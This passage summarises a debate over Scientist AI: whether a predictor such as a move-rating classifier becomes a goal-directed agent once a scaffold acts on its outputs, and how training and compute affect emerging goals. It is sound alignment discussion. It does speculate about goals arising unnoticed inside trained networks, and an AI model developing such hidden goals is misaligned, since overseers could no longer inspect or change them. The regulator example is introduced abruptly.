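Fornasiere and colleagues use a chess engine and a classifier to explain the difference between agents and predictors. The chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, while the classifier learns only to assign accurate probabilities to categories and has no such preference.

In an online discussion of Scientist AI, one critic objected that a classifier trained to label chess moves by quality becomes a chess player once somebody plays whichever move it rates highest. Nothing inside the classifier has changed, and people just call its outputs moves instead of classifications. On this view, calling a system a predictor is little evidence of how safe it is. Fornasiere and colleagues concede part of this, saying that a scaffold can easily give a language model goals.

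A defender of the proposal replied that what matters is how training selected the system. At one extreme is an AI that takes many actions a second over several years and is trained on a company's share price. This training selects directly for skill at changing the world. At the other extreme is a predictor whose training depends only on its outputs, not on their effects. It could still become an agent by accident, but this seems much less likely. A developer can also decide not to connect it to anything that acts.

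The critic is right that the complete system will beat people at chess however its developer trained the classifier. But the goal of winning is in the rule that picks the move, not in the classifier. If a programmer changes "highest" to "lowest" in that rule, the system will play to lose, and the classifier's ratings will be as accurate as before. People can read this goal in the code and change it, which would be harder if the goal were somewhere inside a trained network.

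The critic doubted that developers could easily choose not to create agents. Whenever a predictor's outputs regularly affect the world, some process is turning forecasts into actions, even if nobody designed it as an agent. For example, the regulator only publishes a number, but the depositors and their bank reliably turn the same number into the same result, so a rule for picking the number also determines which banks fail.

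Another participant pointed out that training a predictor without feedback from the world, in order to avoid agency, could have an indirect drawback. If the predictor needs much more computing power to become equally capable, the extra computing power might itself make goals more likely to arise. The training method that looks safest for a given amount of computing power might then not be the safest way to reach a given level of ability. The participant did not know which effect would be larger and thought it might take experiments to find out.
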